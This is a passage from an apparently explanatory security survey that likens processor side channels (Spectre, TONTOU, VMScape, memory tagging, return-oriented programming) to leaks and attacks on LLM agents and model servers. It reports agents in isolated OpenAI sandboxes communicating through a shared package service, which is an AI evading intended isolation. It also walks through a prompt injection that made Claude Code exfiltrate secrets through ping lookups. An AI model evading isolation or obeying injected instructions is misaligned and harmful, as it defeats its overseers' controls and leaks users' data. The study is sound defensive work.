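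*Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, appeared in the same month as *Training Solo* and described a different attack on Intel's isolation. It examined how the predictor learns which privilege mode a branch belongs to. The processor updates the predictor slightly after the branch has run. If it switches from user mode to kernel mode in the meantime, it can label what it learned from the user's branch as belonging to the kernel, and the isolation then relies on that wrong label. Intel's own *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) announced a microcode update and reported no measurable slowdown in standard benchmarks.

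Cloud providers also depend on the boundary between a host computer and the virtual machines, or guests, that customers rent on it. The software that manages the guests runs partly in the host's kernel and partly as an ordinary user-mode program, often QEMU. Processor makers had prevented guests from steering predictions in the host's kernel, but VMScape, from ETH Zurich, showed in 2025 that a guest could still steer them in the user-mode program. SecurityWeek reports that this was possible because the isolation did not account for privilege levels within the host and guests. The attack worked with default settings.

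According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, the researchers read the host's memory at 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Such keys are usually only a few dozen bytes long, so finding the key probably took most of that time. OODA Loop lists the affected machines as AMD's Zen processors and older Intel ones, but the Linux kernel's *VMSCAPE* page also includes Intel's Alder Lake and newer generations, which makes it the better guide for operators. Intel neither offered nor needed a new hardware fix. Its *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) explains that Intel engineers worked with Linux developers to apply existing protections to the user-mode part as well.

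### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

Each of these repairs cleans or isolates some part of the predictor and relies on it staying that way until the kernel uses it. Trujillo and Yan attacked this assumption in TONTOU, which stands for "time of neutralization to time of use", after a software flaw in which a program checks something and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. Cleaning the predictor and using it are separate events, so there is always a gap between them. Intel's processors clean or isolate the branch history on entry to the kernel, which can leave a long gap. Safe RET cleans the return stack buffer immediately before each return, which on AMD's Zen 2 processors leaves a gap of two instructions, or six bytes.

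The attacker in the study can run any program on a Linux machine but has no special privileges, and all of the default protections against Spectre v2 are on. The attacker exploits interrupts, which make the processor stop its current work and run a kernel routine, for instance when a timer runs out. Linux lets ordinary programs set timers to the nanosecond, so the attacker can time an interrupt to make the kernel run extra code after the predictor is cleaned and before it is used. That code can change the predictor again.

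Kernel developers had regarded such interruptions as harmless because the code that handles an interrupt belongs to the kernel. Trujillo and Yan used that code in attacks. On Intel processors, they triggered the same interrupt before a training branch and before the victim's branch. This gave the two branches similar histories, so the predictor failed to distinguish them. On AMD processors, they combined the interrupt with Inception, an attack that Safe RET was designed to stop. The return stack buffer filled with the attacker's addresses after Safe RET had cleaned it, so the attack worked again.

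An attacker hits a gap of two instructions mostly by trying many times. The researchers slowed the processor at that point by pushing the instructions out of its nearest caches, and between 5 and 12 per cent of their interrupts then landed in the gap. In about 2 per cent of attempts, the interrupt landed there while the processor held values they controlled, which they needed to choose what to read.

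They then measured how often an interrupt caused a wrong prediction in test code they had added to the kernel. The rate was 0.75 per cent on Zen 2, 0.22 per cent on Intel's recent Arrow Lake and 0.037 per cent on the older Cascade Lake. On AMD's Zen 4 it was zero, apparently because Inception does not reach the top entry of that processor's return stack buffer. Later research has found a way to reach it under certain conditions, so this result does not show that Zen 4 is safe.

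A wrong prediction alone leaks nothing, and Trujillo and Yan built a complete attack only for Zen 2. The attack first had to find the kernel in memory, at a location that changes randomly each time Linux starts. This succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of about nine minutes. The attack then read kernel memory at an average of 5.47 bytes per second, with 91.97 per cent accuracy. At that rate, reading a million bytes takes about 51 hours, and reading the machine's entire 16 gigabytes would take roughly a century.

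The attacker therefore has to know what to look for. The researchers looked for the file that holds the system's password hashes, which are scrambled versions of its passwords. They tested only the places in memory where a file could begin, skipped memory belonging to their own program, and checked whether each remaining place started with the right few letters. They found the file in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. A login attempt made Linux load the file into memory, so the attacker did not have to wait for an administrator to use it.

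### Responses from AMD, Intel and Arm

AMD engineers responded to the attack by writing a Linux patch to handle interrupts that arrive during Safe RET. The kernel now adjusts the processor's registers as if the Safe RET sequence had already finished, and does not run the vulnerable return afterwards. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, but attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET rather than to the processors. The bulletin says the researchers demonstrated the attack on Zen 1, but their paper reports tests on Zen 2 and Zen 4.

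The Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 6.6.150* (2026) shows that maintainers withdrew the first version of the fix for the 6.6 series as "incorrect" and replaced it. An administrator who had installed the earlier update might reasonably have believed the machine was safe. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-68480* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, 4.7 out of 10.

Intel paid the researchers a bounty but plans no new guidance. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) describes the behaviour as related to attacks that its existing advice covers, and says the company has not seen a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. The Hacker News checked that advice and found no mention of interrupts. Arm told the outlet that some of its processors may behave similarly, but that an attacker would not gain "direct deterministic control" over where a branch goes. Arm also considers its existing guidance sufficient.

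As Intel says, nobody has published a complete attack on its processors. On Intel, an attacker would also need to find suitable leaking code among the destinations that the kernel already uses. But earlier work has found such code in Linux, and the tests produced wrong predictions despite Intel's protections, so Intel's position depends on the remaining steps being difficult. A threat model for a shared Intel server should therefore list the attack as unproven rather than prevented.

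Cleaning the predictor again when an interrupt ends looks like a workable fix on AMD processors. On older Intel processors it could backfire, as MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains, because the attack only needs the history to be the same each time, and repeated cleaning would make it the same. Blocking interrupts while the kernel is running would make the computer too unresponsive.

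Software that checks an assistant's actions faces a similar gap. If it approves an email and something changes the recipient before the email is sent, the approval no longer applies. Santos-Grueiro's design guards against this with single-use permissions.

### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for customers. To start them quickly, it puts thousands of customers' programs into a single operating-system process, so the page table does not keep them apart. V8, the engine that runs their JavaScript, separates them instead by giving each its own area of memory. Browser makers stopped relying on this kind of separation to defend against Spectre and moved websites into separate processes.

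Cloudflare's designers tried to deprive attackers of a clock. The time available to a customer's program does not advance while it computes, and the program cannot run several threads or share memory with other customers, either of which could serve as a substitute clock. Researchers still leaked 120 bits per hour in a test setup by using a clock on another machine. Cloudflare then added Dynamic Process Isolation, which monitors how each program uses the processor and moves suspicious programs into their own processes.

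In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested these defences on the live service. The team, from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, attacked only programs it had set up itself. It stole a login token from a neighbouring program, and its tests reached up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16 per cent accuracy.

The frozen clock failed because a program can get the time from another computer. Network delays make such a clock far too imprecise to distinguish a single cache hit from a miss, which differ by only nanoseconds. The researchers therefore made one access affect a long series of later ones, until the difference grew to about a millisecond. They conclude that nobody can rule out remote clocks on a service that lets programs connect to other computers.

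Dynamic Process Isolation failed for two other reasons. It moved a program only after its run had finished, on the assumption that runs were short and an attack would need many of them, but a feature for long-lived connections allowed a single run to last more than 20 hours. The monitoring also divided the number of suspicious events by a count of ordinary activity. A program with 50 suspicious events and 100 ordinary ones has a ratio of 50 per cent, which stands out. With 900 more ordinary events, the ratio falls to 5 per cent. The attack's constant messages to the remote clock counted as ordinary activity and lowered the ratio, so the researchers didn't have to hide anything else.

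The rate of 12 bits per second is close to a best case for the attacker. The researchers kept both programs on one chosen machine and ran the tests at night, when its processors were between 10 and 25 per cent busy. The attack succeeded less often under heavier load. But a real attacker could also choose quiet hours, and could easily get onto the victim's machine, because a request from the attacker's program usually made Cloudflare's software start the victim's program in the same process.

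Schwarzl and Pedersen, who helped write the study, also wrote Cloudflare's reply, *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*. They report that the company has blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it in the previous three years. The old monitoring missed the researchers' own attack, so the finding of no earlier use depends on the other records the company checked. Cloudflare has since changed the monitoring to deal with long runs and heavy network traffic.

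Cloudflare also added two barriers that work without detecting an attacker. One is a V8 feature that removes many of the full memory addresses the attack relied on. The other, in use since September 2025, gives each program's memory one of about 12 hardware keys, and the processor blocks access from a program with a different key. If keys were assigned at random among thousands of programs, two programs would share a key about one time in 12, so the keys alone would stop about 92 per cent of attempts. Cloudflare therefore also arranges memory so that near neighbours never have the same key.

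Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither barrier fully protects against Spectre. Cloudflare made a stronger claim on its documentation page *Security model*, calling the original approach "resistant to the entire range of Spectre-style attacks". The study disproves that claim for the defences in place when the researchers tested them.

The table shows how long it would take, at the reported rates, to leak 32 bytes, a common size for an encryption key, and a million bytes. The times don't account for errors or the search for the secret.

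| Attack | Boundary crossed | Reported rate | 32 bytes | A million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Program to kernel | 503 kilobytes per second | Under a millisecond | 2 seconds |
| Training Solo (fastest version) | Program to kernel | 17 kilobytes per second | 2 milliseconds | 1 minute |
| VMScape | Guest to host | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 9 hours |
| TONTOU | Program to kernel | 5.47 bytes per second | 6 seconds | 51 hours |
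| Cloudflare Workers | Customer to customer | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 8 days |

The slower attacks could not copy a large database in any reasonable time, but they could take a key or a password. So if a machine holds short secrets, a low leak rate is a poor reason to leave an attack out of the threat model. A better reason is that untrusted users cannot run code on the machine, since every attack in the table requires the attacker to run code there.

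### What the processor's specification left out

Hardware designers and programmers share a specification, the instruction set architecture, which defines how each instruction changes registers and memory and which accesses cause a fault. Designers can choose almost everything else, including how long an instruction takes and what it leaves in the cache. That freedom let them make processors much faster without breaking existing programs.

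The difference between a processor's specification and its implementation also explains how Meltdown could get past a correct permission check. Lipp and colleagues point out that the security problem exists only in the implementation. At the level of the specification, the processor discards the forbidden value and the program never receives it. Programmers had built isolation on the assumption that discarded work has no consequences, but the specification guaranteed only correct results.

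Kocher and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether a given piece of code was safe on current processors, let alone future ones. They called for specifications to state what a processor may reveal. They had found that Intel's LFENCE instruction seemed to stop speculation, although Intel's documentation did not guarantee it. After reading a draft of their paper, Intel's engineers told them the company would revise the instruction's definition to include this guarantee, a small step toward the specifications they wanted.

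The same protection can work differently in different products. Trujillo and Yan tested Intel's hardware isolation of branch history on two generations of processor. It prevented every wrong prediction on Raptor Lake but not on Arrow Lake. They suspect that Intel implemented it differently in the newer design. A threat model that records only that the feature is switched on would miss this difference.

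Software has to prevent the leaks that the processor's specification does not cover. In August 2026, AMD (2026) described another timing channel on its Zen processors as a variant of known techniques and advised developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secrets they handle. Cryptographers already write their code this way. The timing of a mail program or a model server can also leak secrets, but constant-time code is much harder to write for such software because almost everything it does depends on private text.

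## Leaks from model servers and agent software

A mail assistant that never mistook a stranger's words for the user's could still reveal what is in the inbox. Processor side channels such as Spectre mainly breach confidentiality, while prompt injection mainly breaches integrity, so stopping one kind of attack is no evidence that a system can stop the other.

### Shared prompt caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. Servers cache the intermediate results, and when a later prompt begins with the same text, they skip the part they have already processed, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can tell from how soon the answer starts that someone else recently sent the same opening text.

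In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent one that began with the same 4,750. The researchers measured how long answers took to start, 250 times for prompts like the second and 250 times for entirely new ones, and compared the two sets of times. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. At least five made changes after the researchers contacted them.

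The researchers could not extract prompts they didn't already know. Guessing a prompt one token at a time requires near-perfect measurements, and the attacker can't simply repeat a measurement, because sending a guess puts it in the cache. A guess also has to match from the beginning of the prompt. In the mail assistant, a private email comes after the developer's instructions and the user's request, so an attacker would have to reproduce both before a guess about the email could match.

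*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to caches that look up entries by text alone, without recording who sent it. Its remedy is to tie each lookup to the customer's identity. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), commercial services now limit sharing to an organisation, workspace or account. But if a company serves all its users through one account, as the maker of a mail assistant might, those users share a cache and are still exposed to the leak unless the company separates them.

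Separate caches save less computation than a shared one. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening, whereas *Mirage* (2026) identifies the loss of shared openings as the drawback of this defence. Both can be right, since users' own text seldom matches but an application's standing instructions are the same for everyone.

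Sun and Xiao show that if providers instead keep one cache and delay the fast answers until they look like slow ones, timing still reveals when the cache was used. A server works through its queue in order, so when one request skips some work, every request behind it finishes earlier. On an idle server, reusing 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests behind finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can measure the time saved from those later requests, even if the provider perfectly disguises the one that used the cache.

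The researchers tested this on their own server, replaying real traffic at up to half the server's capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, the attacker answered "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was in the cache than when it wasn't. Reducing that difference to 10 points on an idle server required adding random delays that averaged 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the test.

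The attacker still has to guess the text, and most guesses will be wrong. If only one guess in 1,000 were in the cache, a positive result might be right as little as 14 per cent of the time. Spreading requests over four servers without regard to what each had cached also cut the 98-point difference to between 2 and 11 points for a single attempt on a 1,024-token text, but it made the cache less useful to honest customers. More generally, Sun and Xiao prove that any speed-up customers can notice from other people's text also reveals something about that text, so if nothing leaks, only the provider benefits from sharing. They recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another.

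### Encrypted traffic and abandoned tool calls

An eavesdropper on the network can sometimes identify the subject of a user's question without having an account with the provider. Many services send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or when it arrives. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, asked 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, many times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the models, on a scale that combines missed conversations and false alarms and where 100 per cent is perfect.

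McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned that topic. Their sample of 11,716 unrelated conversations is too small to support that estimate. If one unrelated conversation in 10,000 caused a false alarm, a sample of that size could easily produce none, but in the projected scenario the eavesdropper would get five false alarms for every conversation correctly found.

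OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a response. On Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, but the researchers judged that exploiting the remaining leak was probably impractical with current techniques. On OpenAI's version of the model, sending tokens in groups of five or mixing in decoy packets had a similar effect, though the decoys doubled or tripled the traffic.

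Agents can also leak information through work they later abandon, much as a processor does in speculative execution. Some save time by sending likely tool calls before they know which ones they need. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenancy law, but it also searches speculatively for available apartments and loan rates. It never uses those results, but the companies it queried still have the searches.

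In a test with 30 tasks, another model tried to identify a sensitive fact about the user from the calls that outside services received. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time when the agent sent only the calls it needed, and 97 per cent when the agent also sent calls it guessed it might need. Neither cleaning up the record afterwards nor limiting the guesses to read-only tools made any difference. Rewording sensitive searches before sending them lowered the rate to 53 per cent, and answering them with a local substitute lowered it to 42 per cent. An outside service can read the words of an abandoned search directly, without the timing measurements an attacker needs to detect the faint traces of a processor's discarded work.

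### Noninterference

Labels on data can stop an assistant from copying a bank balance into an email to a stranger. They may not stop the stranger from learning the balance in other ways. The strict standard is noninterference, which means that changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can see. If p is the public input, s and s′ are two possible secrets and O is everything the outsider observes, then

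O(p, s) = O(p, s′)

must hold for every choice of p, s and s′. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them the probabilities of each observation have to match.

Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to email a car dealer about a test drive if the bank's latest message shows a balance above £10,000. The email contains only the sentence "Could I book a test drive on Saturday?", but a dealer who knows the rule can tell whether the balance is above £10,000 by whether the email arrives.

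Repeated actions can reveal more. If the assistant sends a courier an identical collection request for each order a customer has returned, the courier can count the returns. A count from 0 to 15 has 16 possible values, or four bits of information. Tallam and Miller describe the same problem with loops in CaMeL, and note that errors and delays can also depend on secrets. They suggest three remedies but do not test them: combining repeated calls into one, returning successes and errors in the same form, and making sensitive operations always take as long as their slowest case.

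The user may want the dealer to know that they can afford the car, but noninterference would forbid revealing even that. Practical systems therefore need controlled exceptions, called declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026), for instance, can approve a single release of specific content to a specific recipient, but it does not claim to provide noninterference.

### Tracking secrets through an agent's decisions

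To catch the test-drive leak, software has to label the decision as well as the message. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has a model write a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker then follows the labels through the plan. Every action inside a condition or loop inherits the label of whatever controls it. The request to the dealer depends on the secret balance, so it counts as secret even though its words are harmless. If the email tool may send only public information, the checker rejects the plan. The checker uses only the labels, not the balance itself, so the rejection doesn't reveal the balance either.

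Systems that check labels while a program runs can miss this kind of leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two examples in CaMeL. In a simplified version of the first, a program begins with a public note that the user is rich and changes it only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the note as secret, and a later step can act on it openly. The second leak comes from an ordinary retry loop that runs outside CaMeL's tracking. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal the answer to another yes-or-no question about that secret. Fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

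Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove a form of noninterference for every program in it. The theorem does not cover what an outsider learns from whether a program finishes. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), guarantees the narrower property of explicit secrecy and deliberately does not track secrets that affect only which steps run.

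Security guarantees for agent software most often leave out timing. *APPA* (2026) puts hidden timing channels outside its formal scope. *PerMIT* (2026), which has machine-checked theorems about agents' stored memories, excludes leaks through timing and through whether a program finishes. Girrens and Wang leave out side channels below the software they trust. None of these guarantees would cover leaks through the prompt cache, even if every label in the agent were correct.

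An agent can also reveal a secret by refusing to delete it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack in which an outsider asked an agent to tidy a list that mixed true private facts with invented ones. The entries the agent refused to delete were the true ones. In tests with real Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7 per cent of the private items leaked under an earlier defence. None leaked under the paper's own defence, FlowSeal, which checks everything the agent writes or shares. FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. However, it relies on a separate model to judge whether an output reveals a secret, so these results do not guarantee that it will stop every leak.

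Strict tracking can reduce performance much more. In Girrens and Wang's tests, agents completed 53.0 per cent of tasks without the label checks and 29.0 per cent with them. Most of the loss came from integrity checks, which stopped untrusted data from influencing trusted actions, so checks that only kept secrets would reduce completion by less. Fixing the plan in advance had already limited successful attacks to four out of 949, so the checks improved security only slightly in these tests, by stopping those four.

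In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed roughly half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. A sound guarantee therefore need not halve an agent's usefulness, although they tested only banking tasks.

### Attention and shared processor state

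Attention can be compared to a processor's shared cache or branch predictor, because both mix material from sources that should stay separate. This mixing is a problem for software that tracks labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that when a model reads several texts, the only safe assumption is that its output carries all their labels. Once an email assistant has read an entire inbox, everything it writes counts as both secret and untrusted, so the labels no longer help decide what it may send.

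The comparison is limited because sharing serves a different purpose in processors than in language models. A processor shares its cache and branch predictor to save time, and correct programs would give the same results without them. Engineers can divide these parts, clear them or turn them off, and mainly lose speed. A model uses data through attention, so removing this kind of sharing would remove the function the user wanted.

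Prompt caching shows the difference within a single server. The cache stores results from the attention calculation, but giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers without changing what the model attends to. The answers also stay the same, apart from tiny numerical differences like those Gu and colleagues noticed in one model's output. Attention works only within a prompt, so it can't carry data from one customer's inbox to another's.

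The caches, queues and services around the model are closer counterparts to shared processor state. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and evaluation. The sandboxes restricted direct network connections, but all the agents could use the same service for downloading software packages. The agents could change information stored by that service, and they used this to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

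## Attacks that use only permitted data and permitted operations

Non-executable memory stops a processor from running an attacker's data as code, but it doesn't fix the bugs that let attackers write to memory they shouldn't. An attacker who exploits such a bug can still do harm with code and data that the program is allowed to use. Language models have a similar weakness, because a model that never obeyed instructions in a stranger's email would still have to use the information in it.

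### Reusing code that is already there

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) explains that an attacker who exploits a buffer overflow must first divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something the attacker wants. Making memory non-executable prevents only the simplest way of doing the second, which is to supply new instructions.

A programmer known as Solar Designer wrote an early patch that stopped programs from running code on the stack, the area of memory that holds the address each routine returns to. Solar Designer also suggested a way around the patch, in which the attacker overwrites a return address so that the program "returns" into a routine of libc, the standard library that nearly every Unix program loads. Shacham (2008), in *Return-Oriented Programming*, dates this return-to-libc attack to 1997, several years before processors had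 a no-execute bit.

Defenders still thought non-executable memory was worthwhile because return-to-libc seemed much weaker than injected code. An attacker could call library functions in sequence but could not make the sequence branch, and the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions. Shacham's 2007 paper introduced return-oriented programming, which overcomes both limits and calls no functions. It chains together fragments of two or three instructions that each end in a return, and the attacker's values on the stack determine which fragment runs next. With enough fragments, an attacker can carry out any computation.

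The fragments are hard to remove because many of them are accidental. Instructions on Intel-type processors vary in length, and a processor that starts reading in the middle of one may find a different, valid instruction. Shacham compares this to English without spaces, where a reader can pick out words that the writer never intended. A search of one version of libc found thousands of usable sequences. Accidental instructions make the attack easier, but it can work without them. A later journal article, also titled *Return-Oriented Programming*, extended the method to SPARC, a very different design whose instructions have a fixed length and so contain no accidental ones.

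### Devices with separate memories for code and data

Some small devices separate code from data physically. The processor in the Micaz, a wireless sensor, fetches instructions only from its program memory, and ordinary instructions can write only to its data memory. In *Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices*, Francillon and Castelluccia (2008) showed that an attacker can still inject code remotely, which many researchers had believed this separation made impossible.

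Each sensor has a bootloader, a small program that is allowed to copy data into program memory so that owners can update their sensors without collecting them. Francillon and Castelluccia used a buffer overflow to run fragments of the bootloader's code in an order its programmers had not intended. These fragments copied the researchers' own program from data memory into program memory. Each radio packet could carry only 28 bytes, so the researchers first had to assemble the program in data memory, one byte per packet. Once installed, the program survived a restart and could include a module that spread it to other sensors.

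The attack required an exploitable bug and knowledge of the sensor's code, which an attacker could get from a captured device. A chip that allowed no remote changes to program memory would have prevented it. Francillon and Castelluccia note that such chips are rarely used, because changing their programs requires physical access. The physical barrier was sound, but the owners needed a way to change programs remotely, and the attackers used it.

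### Changing data without diverting the program

Return-oriented programming still sends a program along a path its programmers didn't intend. Engineers responded with control-flow integrity, which checks that each jump goes somewhere the program's code allows. Data-only attacks pass this check because they don't alter the jumps.

*Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated such attacks on real file, login and web servers. One file server gave itself administrator privileges for a particular operation, then returned to those of the logged-in user, whose ID number it kept in memory. The researchers used a memory bug to change the stored number to 0, the administrator's ID on Unix systems. As a result, the server kept its administrator privileges and let the researchers use them to read and write files, while running only its own code in the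 usual order.

The attacks targeted settings, user identities, input the program had already checked, and the yes-or-no results of security decisions. Chen, Xu and colleagues thought attackers rarely bothered with such data because hijacking the program was easier and required less knowledge of how it worked. They predicted that attackers would target it more often as defences against hijacking improved.

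*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that data-only attacks can perform arbitrary computation. Programs constantly copy values and add them together. If an attacker controls which values a program uses for these steps, and a loop in the program repeats them, the steps can serve as the attacker's instructions. The researchers found 7,518 such steps in nine programs and confirmed that known attacks could reach 1,273 of them. Eight of the programs had every kind of step that arbitrary computation requires, but the researchers confirmed in only two that an attacker could chain the steps together. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) surveys the work since then and concludes that the threat still lacks an adequate response.

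### Memory tagging

Memory tagging is meant to catch the bug before an attacker can use it to change code or data. Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag. A pointer, a value that holds a memory address, also carries a tag in bits that the address doesn't need. The processor compares the two tags at each access and raises a fault if they differ. When a program reserves a block of memory, the software usually picks the block's tag at random, so a pointer that strays into a neighbouring block will probably have the wrong tag.

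Four bits allow 16 tags, so a blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, or 6.25 per cent. If the tags changed after every crash, an attacker would need 11 attempts for a slightly better than even chance:

1 − (15/16)^11 ≈ 0.51

Failed attempts normally crash the program, and repeated crashes alert the administrator. The protection therefore works only if the attacker cannot learn a tag or test a guess without causing a crash. Speculative execution can make both possible, because the processor discards a wrong guess before it causes a fault.

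*PACMAN* (Ravichandran, Na and colleagues, 2022) first used this against pointer authentication, a related protection that adds a cryptographic code to a pointer so that the processor can detect changes to it. On Apple's M1 chip the code has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. The researchers made the kernel test each guess during speculative execution, then used a timing side channel to see whether the guess was right. Each test took 2.69 milliseconds, so trying every value would take about three minutes. In 50 runs, the attack found the correct code 45 times and never returned a wrong one.

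PACMAN needs an existing memory bug, and Ravichandran and colleagues added one to the kernel for their demonstration. MIT CSAIL's *The PACMAN Attack* (2022) says they knew of no real attacker using the method, and lists nine of Arm's own processor designs that are also vulnerable. They warn that the same approach could threaten any defence that relies on crashing the program after a wrong guess.

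Memory tagging is such a defence. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Google's Pixel 8 phone and found that a wrong tag changed what the processor loaded into its cache during speculation. Attacks on the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel recovered tags with over 95 per cent success in under four seconds. Google's Project Zero had looked for this kind of leak earlier and found none.

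Android's security team called the leak a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8 and decided to address it in Android's use of tagging. Chrome's team decided against a fix, because the part of the browser under attack was never meant to keep memory contents or tags secret. Kim and colleagues partly agreed, since Chrome did not turn its tagging defence on by default. The Chrome team's reason makes sense for confidentiality, but if a system relies on secret random tags to protect integrity, a leak that reveals them is also an integrity problem.

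### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement and the M5 exploit

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, announced in 2025, describes a more thorough version of memory tagging that is always on in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. It has three main parts. Software first places different types of data in different pages, so that a bug in handling one type rarely reaches another. An enhanced form of MTE then separates small items of the same type. Finally, other protections keep the tags secret.

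Several of Apple's design choices respond to known weaknesses. MTE can report a wrong tag later instead of stopping the access, which makes programs faster but gives an attacker time to act. Apple uses only the immediate check. The original MTE also did not check access to untagged memory, where programs keep some of their settings, so a data-only attacker could change them more easily. The enhanced version makes this harder. Apple also designed its chips so that a tag's value cannot affect speculative execution, which is meant to prevent leaks like TikTag. Its defence against the first variant of Spectre is only partial. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code for a better than 95 per cent chance of success, or fewer if one of them was related to the bug.

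Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild earlier spyware attacks to work despite the new protections, but could not restore any of them, even with new bugs. Apple acknowledged that some bugs would still be usable, such as an overflow within a single block of memory. Every byte in the block has the same tag, so an overflow from one field into the next passes the check. Apple called such bugs extremely rare and said few would lead to a complete attack.

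In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public kernel memory exploit on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and these protections turned on. The data-only attack used two bugs. It started from an ordinary user account, made only normal system calls and ended with full administrator control. One of Calif's researchers found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the bugs and assisted throughout. According to Calif, the model found them quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past the new protections also took human expertise.

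Apple released a fix in macOS 26.6 on 27 July (Apple, *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6*, 2026). Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026), who built the exploit at Calif, confirmed that the release contained the fixes and said they had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March.

The exploit does not disprove Apple's results. Apple had tested its protections against attacks on iPhones, many of which have to start from outside the device, whereas Calif's attacker already had an account on a Mac. Apple also promised only to make attacks much more expensive. But a small team took less than a week to get from the bugs to a working exploit, so an attack can take less work than five years of engineering might suggest, at least for experts with a capable model. A threat model that rules out memory attacks because of memory tagging would be wrong. A tag shows whether a pointer belongs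 to a block of memory, but the processor cannot check whether the value being written there is one the program should have.

### When the mail assistant believes a false statement

Agents can also misuse permitted operations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and instructions hidden in a file made the agent put secret data into that lookup. As in return-to-libc, the attacker used something already permitted for a purpose the designers had overlooked.

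That attack still needed the model to obey a stranger, so perfect separation of instructions from data would have stopped it, but other attacks would still work. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send an invoice to the address in a customer's latest message. That message is actually from a stranger posing as the customer, and it says the accounts department has a new address. It contains no instruction, and the assistant treats it purely as data. The assistant copies the address into the recipient field, as the user asked, and the invoice goes to the stranger.

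False content can affect other tasks too. If the user asks the assistant to accept the cheapest of three quotes, a seller can win by leaving out a compulsory fee. If the assistant searches the inbox for the landlord's advice about the boiler, a stranger's message that repeats the likely search words may come up first. A message falsely claiming that a bill has been paid may stop the assistant from sending a reminder. This has the same effect as changing one of the yes-or-no values in the server attacks, but the sender doesn't need to exploit a bug.

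*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore argues that separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough, because hostile data can still corrupt a tool's arguments. A policy check on the tool call may not help either. In the invoice example, the check can verify that the email address is valid and came from the message the user meant, but not that it belongs to the customer.

A digital signature could show that the customer's account sent the message, which would stop an impostor with a different account. But the paper points out that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is correct. A signature would not expose the seller's missing fee or an intruder using the customer's own account. For the invoice, a better check would compare the new address with the user's address book and ask the user about any difference. This adds work for the user, who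 may approve the change without looking closely. Invoice fraud already fools people this way, so the risk would remain even if the assistant did the job as well as a careful clerk.

### The cost of ignoring untrusted text

A model could avoid some false statements by giving less weight to what strangers write, but it would also lose information that the user needs. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defences against prompt injection cause this loss. An ordinary attack test can't detect it, because a model that correctly treats an injected sentence as data gets the same score as one that drops the sentence.

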